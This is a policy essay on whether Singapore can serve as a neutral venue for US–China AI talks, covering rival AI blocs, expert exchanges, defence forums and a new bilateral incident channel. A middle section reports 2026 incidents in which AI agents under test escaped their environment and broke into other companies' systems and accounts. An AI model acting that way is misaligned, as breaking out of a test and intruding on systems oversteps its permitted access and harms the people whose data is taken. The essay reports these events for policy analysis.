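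The case for WAICO has some merit. Every country can discuss AI rules at the United Nations, but the UN has no chips, cloud capacity or models to hand out. WAICO offers training, joint projects and help matching countries that need technology with those that supply it. Chinese companies also publish many models that anyone can download and run.

American policy has strengthened the argument for hedging. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to US nationals. Washington later lifted the order, but India still asked for assurances that it would not happen again, so its membership in Pax Silica had evidently not guaranteed access. Chinese supply may not be much safer, since Beijing has been considering its own limits on foreign access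 to some leading models.

The treaty also leaves China plenty of influence beyond its single vote. WAICO has its headquarters in China, and Sytnik notes that the treaty sets no limit on how much of WAICO's voluntary funding can come from one donor. WAICO plans to help write technical standards but has no permanent independent scientific body. Without such a body or any American members, it cannot take over the ISE's work.

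The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) can also be a platform for attacks on Washington. At its first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official accused the United States and Israel of using AI in a wartime attack that killed 168 schoolchildren, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Singapore's diplomats already sit through such speeches at the UN, but at WAICO they would be doing so in an organisation that Washington regards as a rival.

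Beijing denies that joining WAICO means taking sides. In November its ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, said China would welcome the United States as a member, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The US administration is very unlikely to accept, but China loses nothing by offering, and the invitation makes an American ban on dual membership look more like the move that divides countries into camps.

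### The pressure to choose

Washington did not ask for exclusivity at first. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said he had no interest in a "purity test" for partners that also worked with China. Wong and colleagues report that he argued a country applying such a test would soon have no friends left.

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), a Reuters report of 14 August, describes a draft State Department letter to 35 countries, including members of Pax Silica. The 35 are the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a looser text from June. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) summarises the statement as favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

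The letter warns that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It does not mention China. An American official told Martina that the letter was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

However, this is only a draft, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department would not comment. Sytnik notes that Pax Silica has no formal procedure for excluding a member. Since the declaration isn't binding, Washington could presumably stop inviting a country to meetings and projects, so the lack of a procedure offers limited protection.

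Kazakhstan prompted the concern by joining Pax Silica in June, bringing large mineral reserves, and then becoming a founder of WAICO. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* calls Kazakhstan the test of whether the American threat is credible. If Washington lets Kazakhstan stay in both because it wants the minerals, other members will notice. Singapore has no minerals to offer, but its port, chip factories and military cooperation with the United States give it bargaining power.

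China has also applied pressure, apparently by offering rewards. *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before WAICO's founding and offered "exclusive privileges" to those that backed it. Neither government has confirmed the private diplomacy described in this account and the Reuters story. If both are right, a country that joins WAICO gains something from China but may lose something from the US, while a country that stays out only misses China's reward.

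ASEAN governments have not simply sided with one power. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* argues that their choices appear to reflect different development needs and technology partnerships. Malaysia, for example, joined WAICO while insisting on its right to buy chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

### Singapore's answer

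On 9 September 2026, two members of Singapore's parliament asked about the country's position on the rival groups. Digital minister Josephine Teo confirmed that WAICO had invited Singapore and said the government was considering the invitation. She said ASEAN had no common position on either group, so Singapore would decide based on an initiative's objectives, the areas of common interest and how it fitted with existing work. She saw little point in comparing the two groups one-to-one and said Singapore's overall relationship with each partner was what mattered, mentioning its Cyber Dialogue with the United States and its Digital Policy Dialogue with China.

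Teo said in a follow-up answer that it was still hard to tell which standards bodies would become influential, according to *新加坡将考虑世界人工智能合作组织邀请*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao. Singapore would follow several and try to keep their standards compatible, because most companies there also operate abroad.

Treating the two memberships as impossible to compare is sensible for a small trading country. It is also convenient, because nobody can then accuse Singapore of favouring one. But the memberships can be compared quite easily, and Singapore had quickly accepted membership of Pax Silica while it was still considering the World AI Cooperation Organization. There is no sign that it has since joined the latter or declined to.

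In November, Singapore made a gesture to each side within about a day. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday the 15th. On Monday, at an ASEAN–China summit in Manila, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 the Year of ASEAN–China AI Cooperation, according to CNA's *Practical cooperation in digital domain, AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN, China*. He called China "a leader in AI applications".

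Singapore's decision to sign a security text with nine other countries was a stronger commitment than the polite welcome for a programme covering all of ASEAN, including the Philippines, which also belongs to Pax Silica. No country had to give up anything to support a year of cooperation.

Singapore is the incoming ASEAN chair, according to The Straits Times' *Strong bonds between China, ASEAN show way forward amid global uncertainty* (2026), so the programme could still become more important to it. In Global Times' *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026), Xu Liping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said that ASEAN countries could take an active part in China's efforts on international AI governance. Singapore may therefore spend 2027 chairing discussions in which China promotes WAICO to the few ASEAN members still outside it.

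Simanjuntak sees the Pax Silica signature as a hedge with few drawbacks for a country that trades heavily with China but relies on the United States for security. American forces can use Singapore's air and naval bases, and the two militaries have trained together since 1981. She also cites a 2026 survey by the Singapore research institute ISEAS, in which 66.3% of Singaporean respondents would pick China over the United States if forced to choose, up from 47.1% a year earlier. The survey mainly reaches professionals in fields like government, business and research, so it does not measure general public opinion.

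The hedging explanation was more convincing in December 2025 than it is now. Singapore signed the second declaration three months after Reuters reported that Washington might make members choose. A government trying to commit as little as possible could have waited for others to sign first.

### Three meanings of neutrality

People who ask whether Singapore is still neutral may be asking whether it belongs to no bloc, treats both sides alike, or has the trust of both. Any of these can be true of a country without the others.

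If neutrality means belonging to no bloc, Singapore is not neutral. It had close military ties with Washington long before Pax Silica, and joining WAICO as well would put it in two blocs. Teo did not claim this kind of neutrality in her answers to parliament.

Whether Singapore treats the United States and China equally is harder to judge because it depends on the setting. On supply chains it treats them differently, since it has agreed with the United States to protect technology from unnamed third countries that almost everyone takes to include China. At the ISE it has been much more even-handed, with about as many Chinese members as American ones on the 2026 steering committee. A government can run a fair meeting about AI testing while its trade officials take a side on chips.

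A host mainly needs participants to trust that it will admit them, keep private remarks private, and report the discussion fairly. They can trust it to do this even if it has close partners.

There are good precedents for an American security partner hosting talks with American rivals. Qatar, which also signed the San Francisco Declaration, houses a major American air base, yet the Taliban negotiated with Washington there and signed an agreement in Doha in 2020. American forces were already using Singapore's bases when it hosted Xi Jinping's meeting with Taiwan's president in 2015 and Donald Trump's with Kim Jong Un in 2018, and this seems not to have deterred Xi or Kim.

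Those meetings had nothing to do with the American bases, though, whereas Pax Silica and the ISE are both about AI. A Chinese company might accept a host that trains with the US Navy but still worry about one that has agreed to help Washington protect AI technology from "hostile actors".

### When a biased go-between is more credible

One possible defence of Singapore is that bias can help a mediator. *Which Side Are You On?*, a 2003 paper by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, presents a game-theory model in which a biased mediator can be more credible than an impartial one.

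Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. Each has an even chance of winning everything in a fight, so fighting is worth 50 to each on average, before costs. Fighting costs A 10. It costs B 10 if B is tough and 40 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is.

A tough B would get 40 from fighting, so it rejects any offer below 40. A weak B would get only 10, so it accepts 10. If A offers 40, it avoids a fight and keeps 60. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 when B is weak, but a tough B fights and leaves A with 40. When both types are equally likely, the low offer gives A 65 on average, which is more than 60. A therefore offers 10 and ends up in a war half the time.

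A mediator could find out which type B is and advise A. If the mediator only wants peace, it will always say B is tough, because that gets A to make the generous offer. A knows this and ignores the advice. A mediator on A's side would say B is weak when that is true, since A would then keep 90, so A can believe it when it says B is tough. A then makes the right offer each time, its average rises from 65 to 75, and nobody fights.

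The model doesn't fit Singapore's role at the ISE, because Singapore isn't carrying private information between Washington and Beijing there. American and Chinese researchers speak to each other directly, and the organisers publish the result. If an Alibaba engineer claims that a filter removes dangerous training data, an Anthropic researcher can ask how it works and later try it. Neither needs Singapore to vouch for the other, so Singapore's closeness to Washington adds no credibility to what they say.

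A host also makes decisions that the model leaves out. It issues the invitations, sets the agenda and influences the final text, and bias in any of these only does harm. A host can limit this bias by sharing the decisions with people from both sides, as the ISE does through its steering committee and writing team.

Kydd's argument would become relevant if Singapore began passing messages between governments. Suppose Chinese officials privately convinced Singapore that a dangerous incident had been an accident, and Singapore advised Washington not to retaliate. American officials would have more reason to believe a Pax Silica partner than a country that only wanted to calm tensions, because a partner would also want them to respond to a real attack. But Beijing would have no such reason to believe Singapore's account of American intentions, and Singapore's membership would probably make Beijing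 trust that account less.

### Whether membership disqualifies Singapore

A Chinese official could make a reasonable case against Singapore as a host. Singapore has twice endorsed texts about keeping technology from countries like China. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the United States sets the rules for the coalition's economic support, so Singapore may not get to decide what its commitments mean. Once the security working group starts, Singaporean officials could be exchanging information with the State Department one week and hosting Huawei engineers the next. Even without evidence that Singapore had leaked anything, the official could deter Chinese companies from attending by telling them the trip was unwise.

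So far, Chinese organisations have behaved as if none of this mattered much. The second ISE, held five months after Singapore joined Pax Silica, drew more Chinese contributors than the first, including people from large companies and a ministry's research academy. Staff of Chinese state bodies generally need permission to travel for work, so some officials presumably knew Singapore had signed and approved the trips anyway.

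Beijing's invitation to Singapore to join WAICO also suggests that it does not think Pax Silica has made Singapore an American proxy. If it did, it would have had little reason to offer Singapore a vote in the organisation.

This evidence is enough to reject the claim that joining Pax Silica automatically disqualified Singapore, but it does not show that China trusts Singapore. The Chinese companies may have come because American laboratories were attending, and tolerated Singapore as the host. That would be fine for the ISE as long as the Americans keep coming, but China would have no reason to stay with Singapore if another city could attract the same people.

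The attendance figures also date from May 2026, before WAICO existed, before Reuters reported on the draft letter and before the San Francisco Declaration, so they are a fair test of the first signature's effect but not of the second's. It would be a bad sign if the Chinese companies disappeared from the 2027 list and only academics remained, or if the Chinese members left the steering committee.

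Washington may be more likely than Beijing to object to a country joining both groups. Beijing accepted Kazakhstan as a founder of WAICO and invited Singapore, although both already belonged to Pax Silica. American officials have drafted a letter that would forbid membership in both. If Singapore joined WAICO to look even-handed, it would probably gain a little goodwill in Beijing but risk losing much more in Washington, and that loss could discourage American laboratories from attending the ISE.

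Observer status, which Bangladesh chose when it joined WAICO, might suit Singapore better. The objection in the draft American letter is to "membership" of rival initiatives, so it might not formally cover observers. Singapore could follow WAICO's work on standards, as Teo said it wants to do with such bodies, without voting or being a founding member. A US administration that wanted to make an example of a country could still object, but it would have to explain why it was punishing a partner for observing WAICO while inviting China to its own talks.

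## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the value of a venue in a crisis

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, and over the next two months other American laboratories disclosed similar accidents. The crisis argument is that a trusted venue matters most when something has gone badly wrong, and these incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of it. Singapore had held its second exchange less than eight weeks before the break-in.

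### The four premises

The crisis argument works only if all of these are true:

1. Official channels between Washington and Beijing can close when tension rises.
2. Experts who already know each other can go on talking when officials can't.
3. A neutral place lets them meet without either side seeming to yield.
4. What they say reaches people who can act on it.

Official channels between the United States and China have repeatedly closed during disputes. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, also points to the pullbacks that followed NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese jet. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in early 2023,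 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the two militaries' emergency telephone link, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

Unofficial contacts have lasted better. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI in national security around 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says it continued under two American presidents and through the pandemic, reaching its ninth meeting in February 2024. That period includes the months when Beijing had suspended military talks. Companies can also make commitments when their governments won't. China stayed out of the intergovernmental statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and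 Governance* (2025) records.

The premise about neutral ground is plausible too. An American expert who flies to Beijing during a crisis looks as if they are asking for a favor, and a Chinese expert may not get a visa to visit Washington. But the place does not have to be Singapore, or even especially neutral. Brookings writes of meeting in "neutral countries", which in practice seems to mean little more than countries other than China and the United States, since the ninth meeting was in Munich and Germany belongs to NATO. Another unofficial group met in Thailand in May 2024. *Managing Strategic Competition and Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific* (Kulkarni and Samudra, 2026) reports that 25 senior experts and former practitioners from the region, including China and the United States, met in Kuala Lumpur in April 2026.

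The hardest premise to check is that the experts' conclusions reach anyone with power. The best evidence comes from two Americans who took part in the Thailand talks and spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. The other, an unnamed former senior official, said that without such talks AI "probably wouldn't have been" on the agenda when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023, because somebody first had to make officials on both sides comfortable with the subject. The American team briefed the Pentagon before leaving for Thailand and planned to do so again afterwards, and former officials can also "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues.

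People who give up their time for these talks have an obvious reason to think they matter. Still, the account is specific, and at least one later event fits it. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and the two presidents agreed on much the same thing in November 2024. The order of events doesn't prove that the talks influenced the presidents, since officials could easily have reached that position without help.

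But all of this took years and relied on people who used to work in government. The Americans at the ISE are mostly professors, company researchers and non-profit staff, and few of them have former colleagues at the Pentagon or the State Department they can talk to informally. A professor who learned something important in Singapore might struggle to find out which official to call.

Experts may also misjudge what their governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample was only thirteen people, drawn largely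 from one man's contacts, and veterans of failed talks may be too pessimistic. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that governments will accept what experts agree on.

### Who makes the argument

Shanahan holds that unofficial talks exist for discussions that governments cannot have themselves. In *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Karman Lucero similarly expected political constraints to limit the official dialogue and thought unofficial channels could achieve much more. In China, Tsinghua CISS also suggested after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that keeping channels open "may itself become an important form of risk mitigation".

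Singapore's government has said nearly the same. On 24 September 2026 Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the digital ministry, called for "communication channels that remain open, even when competition is intense", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

These are arguments for unofficial contact or for open channels in general. They support Singapore's role in particular only if the ISE brings together people whom the other dialogues do not. That is probably true of engineers from companies such as Alibaba and Anthropic, but much less true of experts on military crises, who already have their own meetings.

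### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had deliberately reduced some of their safeguards. Between 11 and 13 July, the models, acting as agents, got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

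Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without identifying who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI added that an agent had also got into four accounts on other online services, which it did not name. Anadolu's *OpenAI says experimental AI hacked additional online accounts during security test* (2026) gives this sequence.

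More cases became public. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, and by September Anthropic had disclosed four incidents, according to The Straits Times' *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Google reported one as well. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian healthcare database in June.

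For at least four days, a company knew that someone had attacked it but did not publicly say who, and the developer responsible had not yet told the company. Nobody had intended the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese bank or power company, Beijing would have spent those days with no explanation for a sophisticated intrusion from the United States. In that sort of emergency, a call between two engineers who trust each other could help a great deal.

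But the summer of 2026 did not produce that emergency. Hugging Face is an American company, Australia is an American ally, and no Chinese victim seems to have come to light. Washington and Beijing were also still talking. Trump had visited China in May, the two governments had announced talks on AI, and in September they agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The summer's events can therefore show only whether anyone turned to Singapore when AI agents started breaking into systems, not whether Singapore would be useful if the two governments stopped speaking.

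### Whether anyone met in Singapore

There is no public report that a Singapore-hosted group met to deal with the incidents, or that Singapore passed information about them between the two sides. People who had met at the ISE could still have discussed the incidents in private calls, which would leave no public trace.

Singapore's ministers had good opportunities to mention such a meeting. On 17 September Josephine Teo listed Singapore's work on AI safety, including the ISE, which she credited with identifying research priorities. On 28 October Prime Minister Lawrence Wong cited the Singapore Consensus as a foundation to build on while speaking specifically about learning from incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Neither is reported to have mentioned any exchange of information over the summer. They would have had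 to keep a confidential channel secret, but they could have mentioned an ordinary technical meeting without harm.

One event in Singapore did bring a Chinese expert into a public discussion of the risks. This was the FutureChina Global Forum, where Tan was speaking, which a Singaporean non-profit runs to strengthen business ties with China. On one panel, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, compared AI with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that they had to communicate about nuclear weapons. The other panellists were Singapore's chief AI officer and executives from a bank and a drug discovery company. The forum was a business conference with a session on safety, so it should not count as crisis diplomacy.

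The ISE meets once a year, in spring, and Singapore has apparently not announced any procedure for convening people between meetings, which partly explains the silence. The people who knew most were also the least free to talk. An OpenAI engineer in the middle of a security investigation has to think about lawyers and possibly the police, and is unlikely to call a contact at Alibaba to explain how the agents got out.

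OpenAI also reduced the need for a private meeting by publishing a technical report on 26 August, which any Chinese laboratory could read and use to check its own test systems. A venue would have helped only if participants had used it to share information in less than those six weeks, or to share things that companies will not publish. The companies named in these disclosures are all American. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar accident and kept quiet, a private meeting might be the only place where its engineers would admit to it.

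### What Singapore did in public

Singapore's visible response was to join the European Union and 19 other countries on 21 September in the call for oversight of frontier AI that the leaders of Finland and Norway had initiated. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They also want shared methods for reporting serious incidents and independent evaluators with enough access to judge a model's risks.

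Singapore was the only country from East or Southeast Asia involved at the time, going by the list in The Straits Times. The newspaper called it the only Asian country, but the list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders of 11 more countries, including France and Switzerland, had endorsed the call by late October.

Tan's speech three days later was more modest. He wanted "enough common ground" on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication, without every country having to regulate AI in the same way. On 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further and suggested a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that sets out principles and institutions and leaves the details for later, as the UN's climate convention does. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he also raised the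 idea of an international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

Balakrishnan said it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Singapore therefore avoided a demand that both the US and China had just dismissed. On 14 September Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development, and China's foreign ministry had responded to similar proposals by warning against "fear-mongering".

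The tone had changed again by October, when Wong said it was better to start with his small incident-reporting pilot than with "an elaborate new international architecture". Participants would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He wanted the pilot to cover near misses and to include reports from governments and businesses that use AI, because most safety information currently comes from developers.

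### Does advocacy help or hurt a host?

The case against it is that a host needs its guests to trust that the agenda isn't designed to reach a particular outcome. If its ministers spend September campaigning for an international institution, an American official who opposes one has reason to suspect that the next meeting in Singapore will be part of the campaign. Wong's October speech gave slightly more reason for suspicion. The ISE's contributors had spoken for themselves and left policy out, but the prime minister cited their work in support of a policy, at a meeting that grew out of a declaration neither power had signed.

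On the other hand, governments that never express a view can seem indifferent, and Singapore has an interest in what happens to the AI systems it imports. Its advocacy also gives other small countries a reason to support its meetings. Norway, an encouraging precedent, led the campaign for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which the United States and China both refused to join. An American envoy still went to Oslo in January 2022 to meet the Taliban. But that meeting was not about cluster bombs, whereas Singapore is campaigning on the subject of its own meetings.

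Events since then suggest that backing the September call has done Singapore little harm so far. On 14 October Anthropic agreed to hold technical exchanges with Singapore's government on evaluating its models, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reports. Three of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States in November (Singapore, Australia and the United Arab Emirates) had backed the September call. Washington evidently did not see that as a reason to exclude them from its own coalition, and Wong was still discussing AI cooperation with China that month.

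None of this shows that advocacy helped. Washington and Beijing may not have taken the call very seriously, and a declaration that had started to bind anyone would be a harder test. On balance, advocacy looks like a small risk, which Singapore can reduce by having different people campaign and host. It has mostly done so, apart from Wong's reference to the Consensus.

Singapore's investments could be a bigger problem for its role as a crisis venue than its speeches. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. If an Anthropic agent damaged a Chinese company and Singapore offered to host talks, the Chinese side would be negotiating in a country whose state investor stood to lose if the talks went badly for Anthropic. GIC also invests in Chinese companies, which makes Singapore look a little more neutral, but that probably wouldn't reassure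 the Chinese side during such a dispute.

### The Shangri-La Dialogue

Singapore has much longer experience hosting another forum where Americans and Chinese can meet, the Shangri-La Dialogue, which brings defence ministers and military officers to a Singapore hotel every year. A London think tank, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, organises it, so Singapore's government has less control over it than over the ISE. The dialogue's recent history is the best available evidence of what happens to a venue when US-China relations break down.

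In June 2022, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart in Singapore for over an hour. Two months later, Beijing suspended military talks over Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, and in early 2023 a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Austin invited China's new defense minister, Li Shangfu, to meet in Singapore that June. Beijing refused, according to a Pentagon announcement quoted in CBS News' *China declines invitation to meet with U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin*.

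Austin and Li both attended the conference anyway, and each gave a speech blaming the other country for the lack of dialogue. Austin walked up to Li before dinner and shook his hand, which the Chinese delegation called an unfriendly act, according to The Strategist's *US versus China in Asian security at Shangri-La dialogue* (2024). In the two weeks before the conference, a Chinese fighter had flown dangerously near an American aircraft, and that weekend a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American one.

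This was a clear failure. The two ministers did not talk, even though the venue was open, both were in the building, the danger was real and the host wanted them to. Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, publicly expressed his concern.

Levine and Stephenson, in *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit*, explain that this was deliberate. Beijing sees crisis channels as letting American forces operate near China with more confidence, since a phone call can limit the damage if something goes wrong. Keeping the channel closed makes those operations riskier, which is what Beijing wants. Li had no objection to hotlines as such, since he and Ng had overseen the signing of an agreement to set up a defence hotline between China and Singapore before the forum opened. A government that refuses to use a hotline for strategic reasons will also refuse to talk in Singapore.

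The ministers did meet in 2024, when Austin spent 75 minutes with Li's successor, Dong Jun. But Biden and Xi had already agreed the previous November to restart calls between military commanders, and Austin and Dong had spoken by video in April, according to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*. The leaders restored contact, and the ministers then used Singapore as a convenient place to continue it. DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist* (2024) called the forum a "barometer" for US–China tensions, which is about right, since the forum reflected those tensions without changing them.

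Dong then stayed away in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, told the forum, "I wish my counterpart was here" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia* (2026)). Hegseth had already met Dong in China earlier that month during Trump's visit, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

The two countries' defence ministers used the forum in Singapore to meet in 2022 and 2024, when relations were tense but working. They did not meet formally there when relations were terrible, or when relations were good enough for them to meet in China. This is a narrower role for a venue than the one described in the crisis argument, though relations are often tense but working.

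The forum's record gives more support to the premise about experts, since academics kept coming when the minister didn't. In 2026 Beijing sent military scholars in place of Dong, and the Chinese delegates included Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, asked how much authority a delegation with so many researchers had, and it is fair to ask the same about the ISE.

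### What a venue is worth if the crisis closes it

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether the venue and the official channels fail together. **All the figures in it are invented.** Suppose that:

- there is a 10% chance each year of a serious AI crisis between the United States and China
- direct channels fail in 25% of such crises
- Singapore can still get both sides to come in 80% of them
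- if direct channels have failed and both sides come, the meeting changes the outcome 10% of the time.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, the yearly chance that Singapore makes a difference is 10% × 25% × 80% × 10% = 0.2%, or once in 500 years.

Singapore is probably more likely to be unavailable when direct channels fail, since a government that has stopped taking calls may also stop its people from travelling. Suppose that in 100 crises, direct channels fail in 25 and Singapore is unavailable in 20. In the worst case, all 20 are among the 25, so Singapore is available in only 5 of the 25 crises where it is needed. That is 20%, compared with 80% if the two failures were unrelated.

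| | Failures unrelated | Same crisis closes both |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a year | 10% | 10% |
| Direct channels fail | 25% | 25% |
| Singapore open when they have failed | 80% | 20% |
| Meeting changes the outcome | 10% | 10% |
| **Yearly chance of making a difference** | **0.2%** | **0.05%** |

Singapore is equally reliable overall in both columns, but it has lost three quarters of its value in the second because it fails at the times that matter most.

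If changing the outcome prevented $100 billion of damage, a 0.05% chance of doing so each year would be worth $50 million a year, far more than a three-day conference is likely to cost. Singapore's own contribution falls to $5 million if Kuala Lumpur or Geneva could have hosted the same meeting in nine cases out of ten, and to $500,000 if a meeting also changes the outcome 1% of the time rather than 10%. Nobody has good evidence for how often a meeting changes the outcome, so supporters and sceptics can both get the answer they want by adjusting that percentage.

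How closely the failures are linked depends on who is invited. China has reportedly barred the founders of the AI company Manus from travelling and told another start-up, MiroMind, not to send its talent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore emerging as neutral ground as AI firms navigate Sino-US rivalry*. Both companies had moved operations to Singapore. If Beijing does this in a fairly calm year, it could easily keep Alibaba's engineers at home in a bad one, though the Tsinghua scholars have a better record of attending. Washington could similarly press American laboratories to stay away.

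When the large Chinese companies arrived in 2026, they made the ISE more useful in ordinary times, but their engineers may be the first people to leave in a crisis.

### Preparing before the crisis

The crisis argument is stronger when it rests on what people can settle beforehand rather than on an emergency meeting. In one of the Thailand group's exercises, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from one imaginary country, Green-Land, to kill a pilot from another, Blue-Land. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe Green-Land's explanation, and that it could prove the killing was an accident only if it had done the work on testing and transparency in advance. The group then drafted standards for investigating such accidents, since neither country would let the other's investigators in.

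The same problem would arise if an American laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese company. The explanation that the agents had escaped from a test was true in July, but a government covering up an attack would say the same thing. An agreement on which records developers must keep, and who would be shown which ones, would make the true explanation easier to believe, even if nobody could travel to Singapore during the crisis.

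Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparation improves the outcome in just 2% of all crises, including those where the official channels stay open. If the chance of a crisis is 10% a year, the chance that preparation helps is 10% × 2%, or 0.2% a year. That equals the emergency meeting's contribution on the most generous assumptions, and is four times its contribution if the crisis that closes the official channels can also close the venue.

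In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren agree that the work has to come first. They recommend shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, procedures for notifying the other side, and joint reviews afterwards. But they want the two governments to do this directly, in a standing dialogue modelled on an existing one between their militaries, which would not need Singapore. Alex Capri is sceptical for a different reason. In the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, he argues that middle powers should build their own expert institutions and deal directly with technology companies. Singapore's agreement with Anthropic is an example of such direct dealing, and Singapore may well learn more about the next incident through it than from a conference.

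A third country could still help. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China wants exchanges on incident reporting and early warning, but objects to China "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States defines alone. An incident-reporting form that American and Chinese engineers drafted together in Singapore would meet that objection better than one from Washington. Wong's pilot needs such a form, but he has proposed beginning with "like-minded" parties, and a form agreed only among friends would do little to help an American laboratory convince Beijing that its agents had escaped by accident.

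## The direct US–China dialogue and the argument that third-country venues are marginal

Washington and Beijing are setting up a system for warning each other about AI incidents, and Singapore has no part in it. If it works, it will provide much of what a third-country host could offer in an emergency. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military AI, but had said very little about how any of these would work.

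### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

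Geneva was a third-country venue, but Switzerland provided only the location, and the US and Chinese governments chose the agenda and the guests. Singapore has a larger role in the ISE, which it convenes.

After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced new talks on AI. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer during trade consultations in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN calls this the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although they had already held AI talks in Geneva.

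Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, but finance and trade officials run the current ones. The finance and trade officials have easier access to their leaders, which helps, but they also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily delay the work on AI.

Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House claimed that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry still called it AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, quickly added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

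### An incident channel without a definition of "incident"

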